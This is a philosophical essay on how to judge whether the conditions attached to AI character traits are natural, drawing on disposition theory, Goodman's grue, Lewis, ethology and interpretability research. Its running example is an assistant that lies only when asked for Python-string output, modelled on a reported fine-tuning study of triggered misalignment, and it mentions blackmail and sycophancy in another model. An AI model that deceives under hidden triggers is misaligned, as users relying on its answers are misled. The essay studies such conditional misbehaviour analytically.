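# Human-Relative and Model-Relative Naturalness in the Conditions of AI Character Traits

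## What a trait condition is and what could make it natural

A character trait of an AI model is a lasting tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. People who build and use language models (programs that respond to text with text) often say that a model is honest or that it flatters its users. Each such description combines a kind of behaviour with a kind of situation in which it occurs, though speakers usually leave the situation out. For example, "honest" is short for something like "gives true answers, as far as it can, when someone asks it a question".

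The condition that speakers leave unstated can determine whether a description sounds like a trait. "Honest when someone asks a question" does. "Honest when someone asks a question, unless the answer has to come back as a Python string" sounds like honesty with an arbitrary exception, or perhaps like no trait at all. Philosophers call such a condition gerrymandered, after electoral districts drawn to include some voters and exclude others. But a condition may look gerrymandered relative to one set of categories and simple relative to another. Most people would find it odd for honesty to depend on whether someone requested a Python string, but a model that has read a lot of code may detect such a request easily. A condition has high human-relative naturalness if people can state it simply in concepts they already use. It has high model-relative naturalness if someone could state it simply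 in terms of what a given model represents, or detect it easily from those representations.

### Traits as dispositions

Philosophers have long studied tendencies of this kind, which they call dispositions. A glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because fragility concerns what the glass would do if struck. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), the blow is the stimulus condition (C) of fragility and breaking is its manifestation (M). On the simplest analysis, an object is disposed to M when C if and only if it would M if C were the case. Words such as "fragile," "soluble" and "honest" leave both the condition and the manifestation unstated, so to reason carefully about such words, we must first write out both.

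The simple analysis is too strict for glasses, since a fragile glass in thick packing would survive a blow (philosophers say that the packing masks the disposition). It is also too strict for language models, which choose their words partly at random and may answer the same question well on Monday and badly on Tuesday. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman have a looser version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also sets out: a thing is disposed to M in C if it would M in a suitable proportion of C-cases, where a C-case is a scenario specific enough to settle everything that bears causally on the outcome. For a glass nobody could write down such a scenario. For a language model it comes close to something that one can store in a file, namely the complete input and the random draws. The trait claim then becomes a claim about probability:

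P(M | C) = Σ w(x) · P(M | x), summed over all inputs x of kind C

Here P(M | x) is the chance that the model shows the behaviour on input x, and w(x) is the weight of that input, with the weights adding up to 1. The model has the trait if P(M | C) is high enough.

Relying on proportions has a known weakness, since there are infinitely many ways to strike a glass and no agreed way to weight them. A language model has only finitely many possible inputs, because each is a limited number of tokens (words and pieces of words) from a fixed stock, but the problem of weighting them remains. Suppose that one request in 10,000 asks for a Python string, and that a model lies in reply to every such request and to no other. If requests are weighted by how often they occur in ordinary use, the model is honest given "any request" with probability 0.9999, and honest given "any request that does not ask for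 a Python string" with probability 1. Both probabilities are above any sensible threshold, so the formula can test a condition that someone proposes but does not help in choosing one.

One could respond by dropping the condition. Barbara Vetter holds that the manifestation alone picks out a disposition, so that a thing is disposed to break if it breaks in a large enough share of the relevant cases. On her account, the model that rarely lies is probably honest, which may match how people use the word "honest". But the account omits when the model lies, which is the one fact that matters to a programmer about to ask for a Python string. It also doesn't specify which cases are relevant.

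### An assistant that lies in Python

Suppose an assistant answers honestly except when the user tells it to return its answer as a Python string (text in quotation marks, as used in the Python programming language). This instruction changes only the format of the answer. The manifestation M is an honest answer, and the stimulus condition C covers every question asked without the instruction.

The example is an idealised version of a real result. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which makes answers like those in the examples more likely. The examples here mixed ordinary helpful conversations with programming tasks in which the assistant provided insecure code without warning the user. The researchers then asked the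 models eight open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and sampled 100 answers to each.

On questions unrelated to programming, the rate of misaligned answers, meaning harmful or malicious ones, stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and below 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mix. The rates rose when the questions came with an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string. With 20% insecure code, they reached 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1, and with 90% they reached 25.0% and 43.3%.

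The imaginary assistant is a simpler case than these models. It lies every time, while the models misbehaved in a minority of their answers. Dubiński and colleagues also counted misaligned answers of every sort in this test and did not score honesty separately.

The researchers fairly describe the trigger as a request for output as a Python string, but they also instructed the model to fill in a template containing a placeholder for "complete code" and a name for the variable that would hold the answer. Any of these features might have triggered the behavior, alone or together. The rates by themselves are consistent with all of these descriptions of the condition.

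### Why the record never settles the condition

This is a case of a general problem that Nelson Goodman (1983) illustrated in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* with an invented word, "grue". An object is grue if it is green and observed before a certain time t, or blue and not observed before t. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, since t is still in the future. If all emeralds are green, one dug up after t will be green, but if all emeralds are grue, it will be blue. The observations fit both regularities, and Goodman wrote of regularities in general that "you can find them anywhere." Nearly everyone still trusts the prediction that the emerald will be green.

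Suppose that a tester has asked the assistant 10,000 questions, none of them with the Python instruction, and has received 10,000 honest answers. The record fits "honest on every question", but it fits "honest except when the answer must be a Python string" equally well. It also fits "honest except on questions about lighthouses", if none of the questions was about lighthouses. Let N be the number of possible inputs and n the number that the tester has tried, and treat a condition as the exact set of inputs on which the assistant is honest. Every set that contains the n tested inputs, along with any selection from the rest, fits the record, so there are 2^(N − n) such sets. With a stock of 50,000 tokens and inputs just 20 tokens long, N is about 10^94, so subtracting ten thousand tests, or even ten billion, leaves the exponent almost unchanged.

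A single test with a Python string would expose the lie, once someone had thought of trying it. But the tester would still have only a finite record, and the same count would apply to the remaining inputs. The tester would also have to decide how far the exception extends. It might cover only Python strings, or any answer in quotation marks.

In *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, John Norton (2004) disputes part of the riddle's force. He says the riddle's new claim is that no account of induction can tell the two continuations apart, and that this claim depends on a perfect symmetry of definitions. To see the symmetry, suppose something is "bleen" if it is blue and observed before t, or green and not observed before t. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue and observed before t, or bleen and not observed before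 t", and would find green the odd one. Norton argues that the dependence on perfect symmetry defeats the novelty. If he is right, the older difficulty remains, which is that a past pattern can continue in many ways. This is enough to create a problem for traits, because a tester who wants to predict anything has to prefer some conditions to others on grounds that go beyond the record.

### Lewis and the length of definitions

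Goodman traced the preference to the language people have actually used to describe the world. David Lewis, the metaphysician whose work dominates the later debate, traced it to the world itself.

Lewis came to this view late. *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* recounts that he had previously thought set theory, applied to possible things, was all the theory of properties anyone would need. *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that on Lewis's view, for any set of actual and possible objects, there is the property of belonging to that set. So there is a property for each of the 2^(N − n) conditions above, but we don't yet have a way to rank them.

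In 1983 Lewis added a ranking of properties by naturalness. He expected physics to identify the perfectly natural ones, of which mass and charge are the usual examples. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, he ranked the others by their definitions in perfectly natural terms, so that the property with the shorter and simpler definition is the more natural. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* measures this by the minimal length of such a definition, with a greater length meaning less naturalness. One of the encyclopedia's examples contrasts being electrically charged with being electrically charged and not part of a fish. "Honest unless the answer must be a Python string" is similar, since it adds an unrelated clause to a reasonably natural property. Those who follow Lewis consider the difference objective, so charge would be the more natural property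 even if no intelligent life had ever existed.

The proposal has well-known problems. Theodore Sider objected in 1995 that ordinary properties such as greenness may have only infinite definitions in physical terms. Grueness would too, so the two would rank as equally natural. Sider has since become more hopeful about finite definitions, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Natural Properties*, he also suggests that an adequate account needs factors other than length. The same notes point out that the ranking may depend on which ways of building complex predicates one permits. This matters a good deal for exceptions, because a condition with an "unless" clause is shorter in a language that has the word than in one that must build it out of "and" and "not". Most philosophers who accept naturalness still treat length as a rough guide, though rival accounts start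 from similarity or from laws of nature.

Lewis's proposal faces a more practical obstacle when applied to the traits of a language model. Defining "question" in terms of mass and charge would require working up from physics through human beings to a theory of language. Defining "question that asks for a Python string" would also require an account of software. Nobody can write out either definition, and the difference in their lengths would presumably be tiny compared with the total. We can keep only Lewis's procedure of fixing the basic terms and then measuring the length of each definition. His own choice of basic terms is of little use here, and any other choice changes the lengths.

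### How much the vocabulary matters

There is a theorem that seems to make this harmless. Andrey Kolmogorov and others developed a measure of complexity in the 1960s that applies to anything one can write as a row of symbols, including a table that lists, for each possible input, whether it meets a condition. The complexity K_A(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program in the programming language A that prints x. The invariance theorem bounds the effect of changing the language. For any two general-purpose languages A and B there is a constant c, the same for every x, such that

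|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c

The proof uses an interpreter for B written in A, which is a program in A that can run any program written in B. Putting this interpreter in front of the shortest B-program for x gives an A-program that prints x, so K_A(x) exceeds K_B(x) by at most the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer interpreter.

If x takes ten million bits to describe, a constant of a few thousand hardly matters. But trait conditions are short, and we need to know which of two is shorter. Suppose that in language A the condition "every question" takes 20 bits and "every question except those that ask for a Python string" takes 70, while in language B the lengths are swapped. The ranking is then reversed, even though each length differs by only 50 bits between the languages, which the theorem allows with c = 50.

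The inequality also guarantees that y stays longer than x in B if K_A(y) exceeds K_A(x) by more than 2c, because then K_B(y) ≥ K_A(y) − c > K_A(x) + c ≥ K_B(x). Trait conditions rarely differ by that much. If the words in a 50,000-word dictionary have codes of equal length, each word takes about 15.6 bits, so a fifteen-word condition is about 78 bits longer than a ten-word one. The guarantee then applies only if c is below 39 bits, which is less than five characters of program text, and interpreters are far longer than that.

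A flip can also occur between two very similar languages. If we add to English one word, "plain", for questions that do not ask for a Python string, the supposedly gerrymandered condition becomes a single word long. Translating back into ordinary English requires only the definition of "plain", so the constant between the two languages is roughly the length of that definition, which is the same length that made the condition look gerrymandered in ordinary English.

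The worry about "plain" matters only if someone or something uses such a vocabulary. Language models give a reason to take it seriously, because they do not work in English words even when they read and write English. A model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers of arithmetic. The intermediate numbers are its activations. A feature is a property of the input that the activations represent, often as a direction. For example, the list of numbers might point further in one direction when the text is in French, and further in another when it contains code. If a model has a feature for "the answer goes into a piece of code", then the exception in the running example might need only one term in that model's vocabulary, where English needs a clause. Fine-tuning could then tie lying to a feature the model already had.

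Even when trainers choose a trait's condition themselves, an English description of it can miss what the model responds to. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a model trained on an invented token meant to mark a special context and keep bad behaviour inside it. A prompt denying that the model was in that context states the opposite condition in English, but it often still set off misaligned behaviour. So did prompts that replaced the token with English synonyms, although the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs that differed only in their random starting point. The trainers' intended condition was short and clear in English, but it did not describe the boundary the model had learned. This leaves open which vocabulary to use when measuring the length of a trait's condition.

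## The case for human categories

One answer is to measure naturalness in the language of the people describing the traits. On this view, a condition is natural enough to belong to a trait only if people can grasp its cases as one kind of situation. "When someone asks a question" passes, and so does "when someone is grieving", although nobody could list all the ways grief appears in a message. The condition for the assistant that lies in Python fails. People understand what a request for a Python string is, but they cannot see what all the other questions have in common that would make them the only occasions for honesty.

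### Trait words and the people who use them

The simplest reason for this view is that words such as "honest" and "kind" are ours, so our usage decides what they cover. Schwitzgebel (2012) makes this idea more precise in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*. A person's dispositional profile is all of that person's dispositions. A stereotype for a property is the cluster of other properties that people would regard as characteristic of anything that has it. On this account, having an attitude, such as gratitude or a love of baseball, is mainly having a profile that matches the stereotype for that attitude well enough. Schwitzgebel thinks personality traits plausibly work the same way. An extravert is someone who has enough of the stereotypical dispositions, such as enjoying parties, talking a lot and taking the lead in company.

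In the earlier *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel gives a stereotype for being hot-tempered that includes responding angrily to minor provocations, cooling off slowly after a fight and becoming frustrated quickly when thwarted. Each entry pairs a condition with a manifestation, and the conditions are human categories. A minor provocation might be a spilled drink, a late reply or a joke about someone's shoes. These have little in common except that people expect a calm person to let them pass.

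Schwitzgebel's examples are mostly people, with a few dogs and imaginary aliens, so his account must be extended to apply to language models. The alien example suggests how to do this. The aliens, from Beta Hydri, trade two ounces of gold for one of molybdenum and feel pleasure when such a trade succeeds. Schwitzgebel holds that they value molybdenum over gold even if their insides turn out to be balsa wood. Conversely, a woman whose brain stores the sentence "giraffes are born six feet tall" does not believe it if she would guess three feet and be surprised to hear otherwise. If this is right, a researcher who finds a direction for honesty in a model's activations has not yet shown that the model is honest. The model must also give honest answers across the situations that people associate with honesty, and a model with very strange internals could do that.

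Schwitzgebel's stereotypes include feelings as well as behaviour, and nobody knows whether language models feel anything. This may be a small obstacle, because he lets us disregard part of a stereotype when everyone understands that it doesn't apply. For example, when we say that a dog believes something, we disregard the part of the stereotype about speech.

He also suggests that we might create stereotypes specifically for animals, such as "territorial", which makes the view less restrictive than it first appears. By default, the judgement of "our well-educated English-speaking peers" fixes a stereotype, but for new or specialised terms a narrower group's judgement can do so. Suppose that people who test language models came to recognise "plain" questions, those without the Python instruction, as a kind. The testers would then be the relevant peers, and a condition that sounds arbitrary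 to everyone else could enter a stereotype. So the account seems to exclude only conditions that no group of people could learn to recognise, which are far fewer than those that sound odd in today's English.

*Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (Moore and Botterill, 2023) disputes Schwitzgebel's account of belief. Someone could agree with the paper about belief, which many philosophers regard as a stored representation, and still think that being hot-tempered consists in matching a stereotype.

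### Situations that only a moral outlook groups together

The case for human categories looks strongest for moral traits. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* quotes a series of cases from the philosopher Simon Kirchin about sharing chocolate with a child. Refusing a child who desperately wants some might be cruel. Refusing can be kind if the chocolate threatens her teeth, but sharing may be kinder after all if someone has just hurt her feelings. Such complications have no obvious end, so nobody can list every situation in which kindness calls for sharing. Margaret Little makes a similar point about cruelty, which covers kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party, but not causing pain with a spinal tap. Little holds that we cannot say what cruel acts have in common without using the concept of cruelty.

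Most philosophers accept supervenience, the claim that two situations cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. John McDowell pointed out in 1981 that, even so, there may be no way to group kind acts together in non-moral terms. They might have no common "shape", as philosophers now put it, except from the standpoint of someone who shares the concern for kindness. Someone without that concern could study a long list of kind acts and still not know which other acts belong on it.

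This would greatly affect description length. "When someone needs comfort" takes four words in a language with evaluative concepts, but in a language confined to neutral descriptions of text, it might have no definition shorter than a list of cases. "When the answer must be a Python string" is short in both. Judged by description length in the neutral language, the Python condition would therefore be far more natural than the condition for kindness, and most people would take that as a reason to use a different language.

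Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith rejected shapelessness in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They start from how descriptive information changes moral judgements. When we hear that someone broke a promise, we judge the act wrong. We change our minds if we learn that it saved a life, and change them back if we then learn that it caused many more deaths.

Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, sets out an argument from learning by Jackson, Pettit and Smith. People meet only finitely many examples of a concept, yet they can classify new ones. The three philosophers think the best explanation is that the examples share some pattern that learners pick up. The pattern may be extremely complicated. If some games have feature F1, others F2 and the rest F3, then every game has the property of having F1 or F2 or F3. Without any pattern, people would be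 applying one word consistently to a mess, which the three philosophers find incredible.

Tsu collects several answers to this. Garfield's is that a pattern people can learn should be fairly short and clear, and nobody has produced a convincing one even for "game". Another draws on Eleanor Rosch's work on concepts, which suggests that learners pick up the features of typical cases rather than something common to all cases. Her subjects took longer to identify penguins as birds than to identify robins as birds. Tsu also imagines an elderly man who dances in colourful costumes for his aged parents. A Chinese observer would see filial piety, but a foreigner could watch several such dances, notice everything they have in common and still not know why anyone calls them pious.

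These answers weaken the argument from learning, but Tsu accepts that they don't show the pattern is missing. The positive case for shapelessness is also weak. Väyrynen notes that McDowell claimed only to be removing a prejudice against it. Väyrynen also argues that whatever makes "cruel" hard to define in other terms isn't specific to morality, since "painful" and some terms in biology behave similarly, and philosophers have had notorious trouble defining "horse" and "red". If he is right, people may need their own words to state a great many conditions, including those for moral traits.

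These philosophers were arguing about human concepts, but their arguments also apply to language models, which train on a finite amount of text and can then classify new cases. If a model classifies cruelty much as people do, Jackson, Pettit and Smith could infer that the text contained a learnable pattern. McDowell's defenders could reply that the text is full of people calling things cruel, so the model learned from the verdicts of insiders. On both accounts, something other than a person has learned the condition. Shapelessness might mean that people need moral words to state the conditions of moral traits, but those conditions could still be simple for a model that has learned the same words.

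Some philosophers write about AI from within this tradition. Joris Graff draws on McDowell, among others, in asking whether AI systems could have moral competence. In *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, Groff and Symons (2023) argue that it is not. Aristotle thought that full virtue requires phronesis, or practical wisdom. They argue that exercising it follows neither rules nor generalisations, so a machine that works by generalising from data could not have it. But full virtue is a very demanding ideal. A model might lack practical wisdom and still reliably give true answers to questions, which is all that the ordinary claim that a model is honest requires.

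### Character learned from human writing

Human categories might fit language models because of how developers train these models, even if the categories have no special authority over traits in general. Developers first train a model to predict vast amounts of text, most of it by people, and then train it to answer as an assistant. The traits in that text mostly appear under the conditions in which people show them. Novelists write characters who lie when cornered or to protect a friend, but hardly ever characters who lie only when someone requests a particular text format. A model that predicts such writing well must represent human traits to some extent, and an assistant built on it may inherit their conditions.

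Research on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 offers some support. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, discusses the findings of Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), who identified directions for emotion concepts in the model. The directions for the present speaker's emotion overlapped with directions extracted from third-person stories. When the researchers intervened on such emotion representations, the model's rates of blackmail and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) changed. The assistant's conduct therefore seems to depend partly on representations that the model also uses for people in stories. Zare cautions that this falls short of character, which would need lasting dispositions that stay stable under disturbance, unfamiliar inputs and changing incentives.

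In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) made a much broader comparison, covering 385 traits. Their human data came from an online quiz in which volunteers rate fictional characters on a scale from 1 to 100 between two opposites, such as cowardly and brave. About 3.4 million raters had supplied 77 million ratings. For each pair of traits, the researchers calculated how closely the average ratings went together across 2,000 characters. If people tend to rate the same characters as both brave and loyal, for example, those two traits are close in the resulting table.

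The researchers then built a matching table for one model, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct. They told it to play characters with extreme ratings, using prompts such as "You are Petyr Baelish from Game of Thrones, known for being cunning." They asked what it would do in ten scenarios per trait. With five characters and three answers per scenario, this gave 150 answers for each end of a scale. A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored the answers so that the researchers could discard those that did not clearly express the intended end. For each trait t, they averaged the activations over the remaining answers at each end, A and B, and took the difference:

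h_t = ā_t(B) − ā_t(A)

The result, h_t, is the model's direction for that trait. Correlating the directions for all 73,920 pairs of traits gave the model's table.

The two tables had a correlation of 0.765, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. None of 10,000 random reshufflings of the model's table reached that figure. Near-synonyms such as "friendly" and "warm" could inflate the correlation, since any reader of English would place them close together, but it was still 0.708 after Geng and colleagues removed pairs within clusters of such words. Two axes accounted for 59% of the variation among the directions. One ran roughly from ignorant to knowledgeable and the other from cold to warm, and psychologists had found both in human impressions decades earlier. The worst matches included scales such as Coke–Pepsi, which volunteers had also applied to fictional people.

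This is good evidence that the model relates traits to one another much as people do, but it comes from a single small model, and the character names may have contributed to the match. On the 220 traits for which the researchers could compare methods, the correlation was 0.635 when prompts named only the trait and 0.775 when they also named a character. One possible reason is that five characters chosen for being cunning probably share other traits that raters associate with cunning, so naming them may have brought some of the human table's associations into the model's answers. The filter was also imperfect. When four people checked 100 answers, 79% of those the filter had kept expressed the intended end of the scale by majority judgement.

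The directions also transferred only moderately to new text. Geng and colleagues took quoted lines from 256 characters not used in the prompts and compared the model's trait profile of each character with the human ratings. The median correlation was 0.328 across all 385 traits. One mismatch was Little John, whose blunt lines scored as cold and self-interested on the model's directions, while people who know the stories rate him as a warm companion. So the profiles reflected how characters speak more than how they act when something is at stake.

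Representing a trait is also different from having it. When the prompts named only a trait, 18 of the 54 morally loaded scales yielded too few usable answers at the harmful end, which Geng and colleagues attribute to the model's safety training. This problem disappeared when the prompts also named a character. The model could evidently give cruel answers in a role without being disposed to cruelty as an assistant. The researchers did not test whether the directions they found control the model's behaviour.

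The scenarios have a more basic limitation as evidence about the naturalness of conditions. The instructions for writing them required people at opposite ends of a scale to respond differently "not because they read the situation differently, but because they prioritize different things." That is a sensible way to isolate a trait, but it holds fixed how the model sorts situations, which is the question at issue.

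Suppose the assistant that lies in Python has the same activations as an ordinary honest assistant when it answers honestly, and the same activations as an ordinary liar when it lies. It then differs from the ordinary honest assistant only in when it lies. None of the ten scenarios requires a Python string, so if the researchers prompted each assistant to play honest and dishonest characters in them, they would find the same direction for honesty and the same correlations with the other 384 traits. A perfect match with the human table would not distinguish the two assistants, so matching trait structure doesn't establish matching trait conditions.

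The argument from training text has the same gap. A model may learn the idea of dishonesty from human writing, then learn in later training to be dishonest under a condition that human writers would not connect with dishonesty, such as a formatting instruction.

### When a human category covers inputs that a model separates

People usually regard a question as the same whether or not the answer must be a Python string, but Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models that were much more likely to give harmful answers when asked for that format. Someone might object that the human category has failed because it groups together inputs that the model treats differently, so a tester who relies on it will misjudge the requests that make harmful answers more likely.

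A defender of human categories can reply that the model lacks the trait. To match the stereotype of honesty, a model must answer honestly across the whole range of situations that people group together. Schwitzgebel's account excuses someone who has a disposition but fails to show it when asleep or in a foul mood, but people decide what counts as an excuse. Most would excuse a model's false statement if a user had asked it to play a villain, but few would excuse one because the answer had to go in quotation marks.

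A person can partly have a trait. Schwitzgebel describes Alfred, a manager who owes his career partly to an older colleague called Bertie. Alfred would react gratefully if Bertie looked rumpled and insecure, but ungratefully if Bertie looked sleek and confident. Schwitzgebel says Alfred is "kind of" grateful, and recommends describing the pattern instead of insisting on a single word. An assistant that is honest about everything except Python strings could likewise be described as "kind of" honest.

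This defence seems right about the word "honest". People who ask whether a model is honest usually want to know whether they can rely on its answers in general, and they can't fully rely on this assistant's. But if every mismatch between a human category and a model counts against the model, no experiment could count against the category. And if testers found similar exceptions to most traits in most models, we would have to conclude that models have hardly any traits, even when their behaviour was regular enough to predict.

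Schwitzgebel's advice to describe the pattern is more useful, but it works for Alfred because English already has words for looking confident and looking insecure. A model's behaviour may change at a boundary that people have no word for, as it did with the invented token that English synonyms failed to capture. Testers would have to find that boundary before they could describe it, and they would need to know which differences between inputs the model can detect.

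## The case for the model's own features

A model's behaviour can depend only on differences that the model detects. It will respond the same way to inputs that put it in the same internal state, however different they seem to people, and may respond differently to inputs that seem alike to people if its internal states differ. So one could hold that a condition is natural for a model if the model represents it simply, even if it looks odd to us. "Honest unless the answer must be a Python string" could then describe a legitimate trait.

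### Causes and learning

The causal argument for this view starts from the fact that text affects a model's answer only through the activations it produces. Write h(x) for the activations that input x produces at some layer of the model. The chance of the behaviour then depends on x only through h(x):

P(M | x) = g(h(x))

Here g is the rest of the computation, so any condition that governs the behaviour is a condition on h(x). An English description of that condition plays no part in the computation, and it helps a tester only to the extent that it applies to the same inputs.

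The equation implies that some condition on the activations exists, but that condition may not be simple. In the simplest case, one direction w in the activations marks a request for a Python string, and the assistant lies whenever the activations point far enough along w, so that w · h(x) > b for some threshold b. But the boundary might also be so irregular that no rule for it is much shorter than a list of the inputs. Both are conditions on h(x), but only the first is natural for the model.

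This view also suggests an experiment in which a researcher pushes the activations along w while leaving the question unchanged. If the assistant starts to lie with no mention of Python, the direction helps to cause the lies. If it doesn't, the lies probably depend on something else.

The learning argument concerns how a trait gets its condition. Fine-tuning makes small adjustments to a model that already represents a great many properties of text. It should be easier to attach a new behaviour to one of those properties than to a property that the model would have to learn first. A toy model shows why. Suppose it multiplies each of its features f_j by a weight a_j, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability p(x) of lying. Let y(x) be 1 if the training example contains a lie and 0 if it contains an honest answer. Standard training then changes each weight by

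Δa_j = η · Σ (y(x) − p(x)) · f_j(x), summed over the training examples x

where η is a small step size. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 examples ask for a Python string and contain lies, while the other 900 are honest, and that the model has so far learned only to lie one time in ten whatever the question. A feature that equals 1 on Python requests and 0 elsewhere has a sum of 100 × 0.9 = 90, so its weight rises quickly. A feature for mentions of animals, present in a tenth of each group, gets 10 × 0.9 from the lies and 90 × (−0.1) from the honest answers, which add up to zero. If the model has no feature for some property, that property doesn't appear in the sum at all.

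The toy model suggests why a learned condition may be hard to describe, although real models have many layers and training can change their features as well as the weights on them. If features for quotation marks and for code templates were also active on exactly those 100 examples, each would have the same sum of 90, and the model would learn to lie in response to a mixture of all three. The template trigger that Dubiński and colleagues used may have worked this way.

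### Sign stimuli in animals

Biologists have worked on this problem for longer. Jakob von Uexküll used the word *Umwelt* for the part of an animal's surroundings to which it responds. Niko Tinbergen thought that experiments could make this vague idea precise. He explained in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (1948) that innate reactions depend on a few features, which he called sign stimuli. The animal ignores everything else in the situation, including much that it senses.

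His best-known example is the three-spined stickleback. In spring the male develops a red belly, claims a territory and attacks other males that enter it. Tinbergen and his colleagues made one series of model fish with red undersides and another in the silver and greenish-black of females. Both series ranged from dead sticklebacks to much cruder shapes. The researchers placed the models in more than 20 occupied territories, in irregular order, and the males attacked the red-bellied ones much more intensely. Realistic models without red had little effect, and red on the back had far less effect than red underneath. A male that had never seen another stickleback responded in the same way. Robins seemed similar. They attacked a bundle of red breast feathers but ignored a complete stuffed young robin with a brown breast.

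According to Tinbergen, the male stickleback attacks things that are red underneath. An observer at a stream would say that it attacks rivals. The two descriptions cover nearly the same cases in the wild, because hardly anything else with a red underside swims into a territory, but only Tinbergen's predicts that the fish will attack a lump painted red underneath. Similarly, a tester whose questions all come from ordinary use may mistake a condition that seems natural to humans for the feature the model actually responds to.

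However, an animal or a model can detect something without reacting to it. Male grayling butterflies chase paper butterflies of any colour, and Tinbergen long thought they were colour-blind. But they strongly prefer yellow and blue when they search for flowers, so they can see colour. Similarly, a researcher who finds a feature for Python requests in a model has found only a possible condition for its lies, and still has to show that the lies depend on it.

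The butterflies also show how cues can combine. A male follows a model more readily if it is dark, flutters and passes close by. Experimenters could improve a white, gliding model equally well by painting it dark or making it flutter. This resembles the weighted sum in the toy model above. So, as Tinbergen pointed out, a cue may still matter even if the reaction persists without it. Likewise, if an assistant lies without the Python instruction, a tester can't conclude that the instruction has no effect.

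Later experiments cast doubt on the stickleback story. In *The Effects of Male Nuptial Coloration On Stickleback Aggression*, Rowland (1982) presented territorial males with dummies with and without red undersides. Overall, the males tended to bite more at the dummy without red, whether they saw the two together or one after the other. Rowland suggested that red signals a male's social and physiological status, so it can intimidate a rival as well as provoke him.

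A condition fixed by an animal's own categories need not look strange to us, and the stickleback's may be one that people would recognise. Sogawa, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Three-spined sticklebacks recognize familiar individuals by facial recognition*, kept pairs of the same sex in adjacent tanks for a week. Males spent about 290 seconds of the first five-minute observation attacking their neighbour, but less than 80 seconds on later days. The researchers then showed each fish photographs that combined the face of its neighbour or of a stranger with the body of either. Both sexes attacked the photographs with a stranger's face more, whichever body was attached. The size of a male's red area made no detectable difference, although with ten males and motionless photographs the study could have missed a modest effect. If Sogawa and colleagues are right, the condition is closer to "when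 a stranger is at the border" than to "when something is red underneath".

The herring gull experiments have a more complicated history. Herring gull chicks peck at a red patch on the parent's yellow bill. Tinbergen describes a test by Friedrich Goethe in which two young chicks pecked 66 times at a stuffed head with the red patch and 26 times at one whose patch Goethe had painted yellow. But when Tinbergen compared patches of several colours, chicks pecked more at black than at red. He later attributed this to having shown the red model more often than the others, and adjusted his data. The biologist Carel ten Cate traced how Tinbergen's later accounts departed from the original data, in an essay whose abstract Machteld (2013) posted on a laboratory blog.

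Ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009), in *Tinbergen revisited*, found that red was the chicks' favourite when they showed all the models equally often, but not when they showed red more often than the other colours. The chicks had lost interest in red disproportionately as they saw more of it. Tinbergen's correction was therefore roughly right, although he never ran the experiment that he later described. A language model with fixed weights is easier to test than a chick because it keeps no memory of earlier questions between separate conversations. Within one long conversation, earlier questions could still affect later answers.

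Tinbergen and Perdeck also found in 1950 that gull chicks peck faster at a thin red rod with three white stripes than at a parent's bill. "When a parent offers its bill" would be a good description of when chicks peck in the nest, but the rod apparently fits the chick's own condition for pecking better than the parent does.

### Features that people cannot see

Research on image classifiers seemed to show that a machine's categories could be useful even when people could not perceive them. An adversarial image is one that someone has altered, often too slightly for people to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) traced these errors, which many researchers had regarded as bugs, to what they called non-robust features. These patterns predict the correct label well in ordinary images but are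 easy to disrupt and make no sense to people.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers altered images towards randomly chosen classes and labelled each image with its new class. A picture that still looked like a dog to people might now be labelled "cat", because only its non-robust features, which people cannot see, matched the label. A classifier trained on these pictures nevertheless generalised to ordinary images, so those features must have carried real information about dogs and cats. This supports the case for model-relative naturalness, because it shows that a distinction can be meaningless to people without being a mistake.

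But not every adversarial image exploits non-robust features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* separates those that do from "adversarial bugs", which reflect blind spots in one particular set of weights. The same distinction could apply to a language model's lies. If an assistant lies on scattered inputs because of unrelated quirks in its weights, and no simple representation unites those inputs, the condition is gerrymandered even relative to the model's own features.

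### Shard theory

Shard theory, a version of this view developed with AI in mind, is a research programme about how rewards in training shape an agent's values. *Shard Theory* applies it to both trained models and people. Udell and Noosphere89 describe shards as computations in a network that steer behaviour and become active in certain contexts. When a shard leads to reward, training strengthens the circuits behind it, which makes the shard more likely to trigger again on similar "cognitive inputs". For example, a child who has enjoyed juice might develop a shard that becomes active when the child sees or thinks of juice and favours plans for getting some.

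Situations count as similar here if they are similar for the agent. Some personality psychologists similarly argue that people's behaviour depends on how each person interprets a situation. Suppose training rewarded the assistant for lying in reply to Python requests. Shard theory would lead us to expect lies wherever the model's internal state is similar enough to its state during those requests. The assistant might also lie when asked for other code formats, but might not when asked to "put the answer in quotation marks", even though that request could produce exactly the same text.

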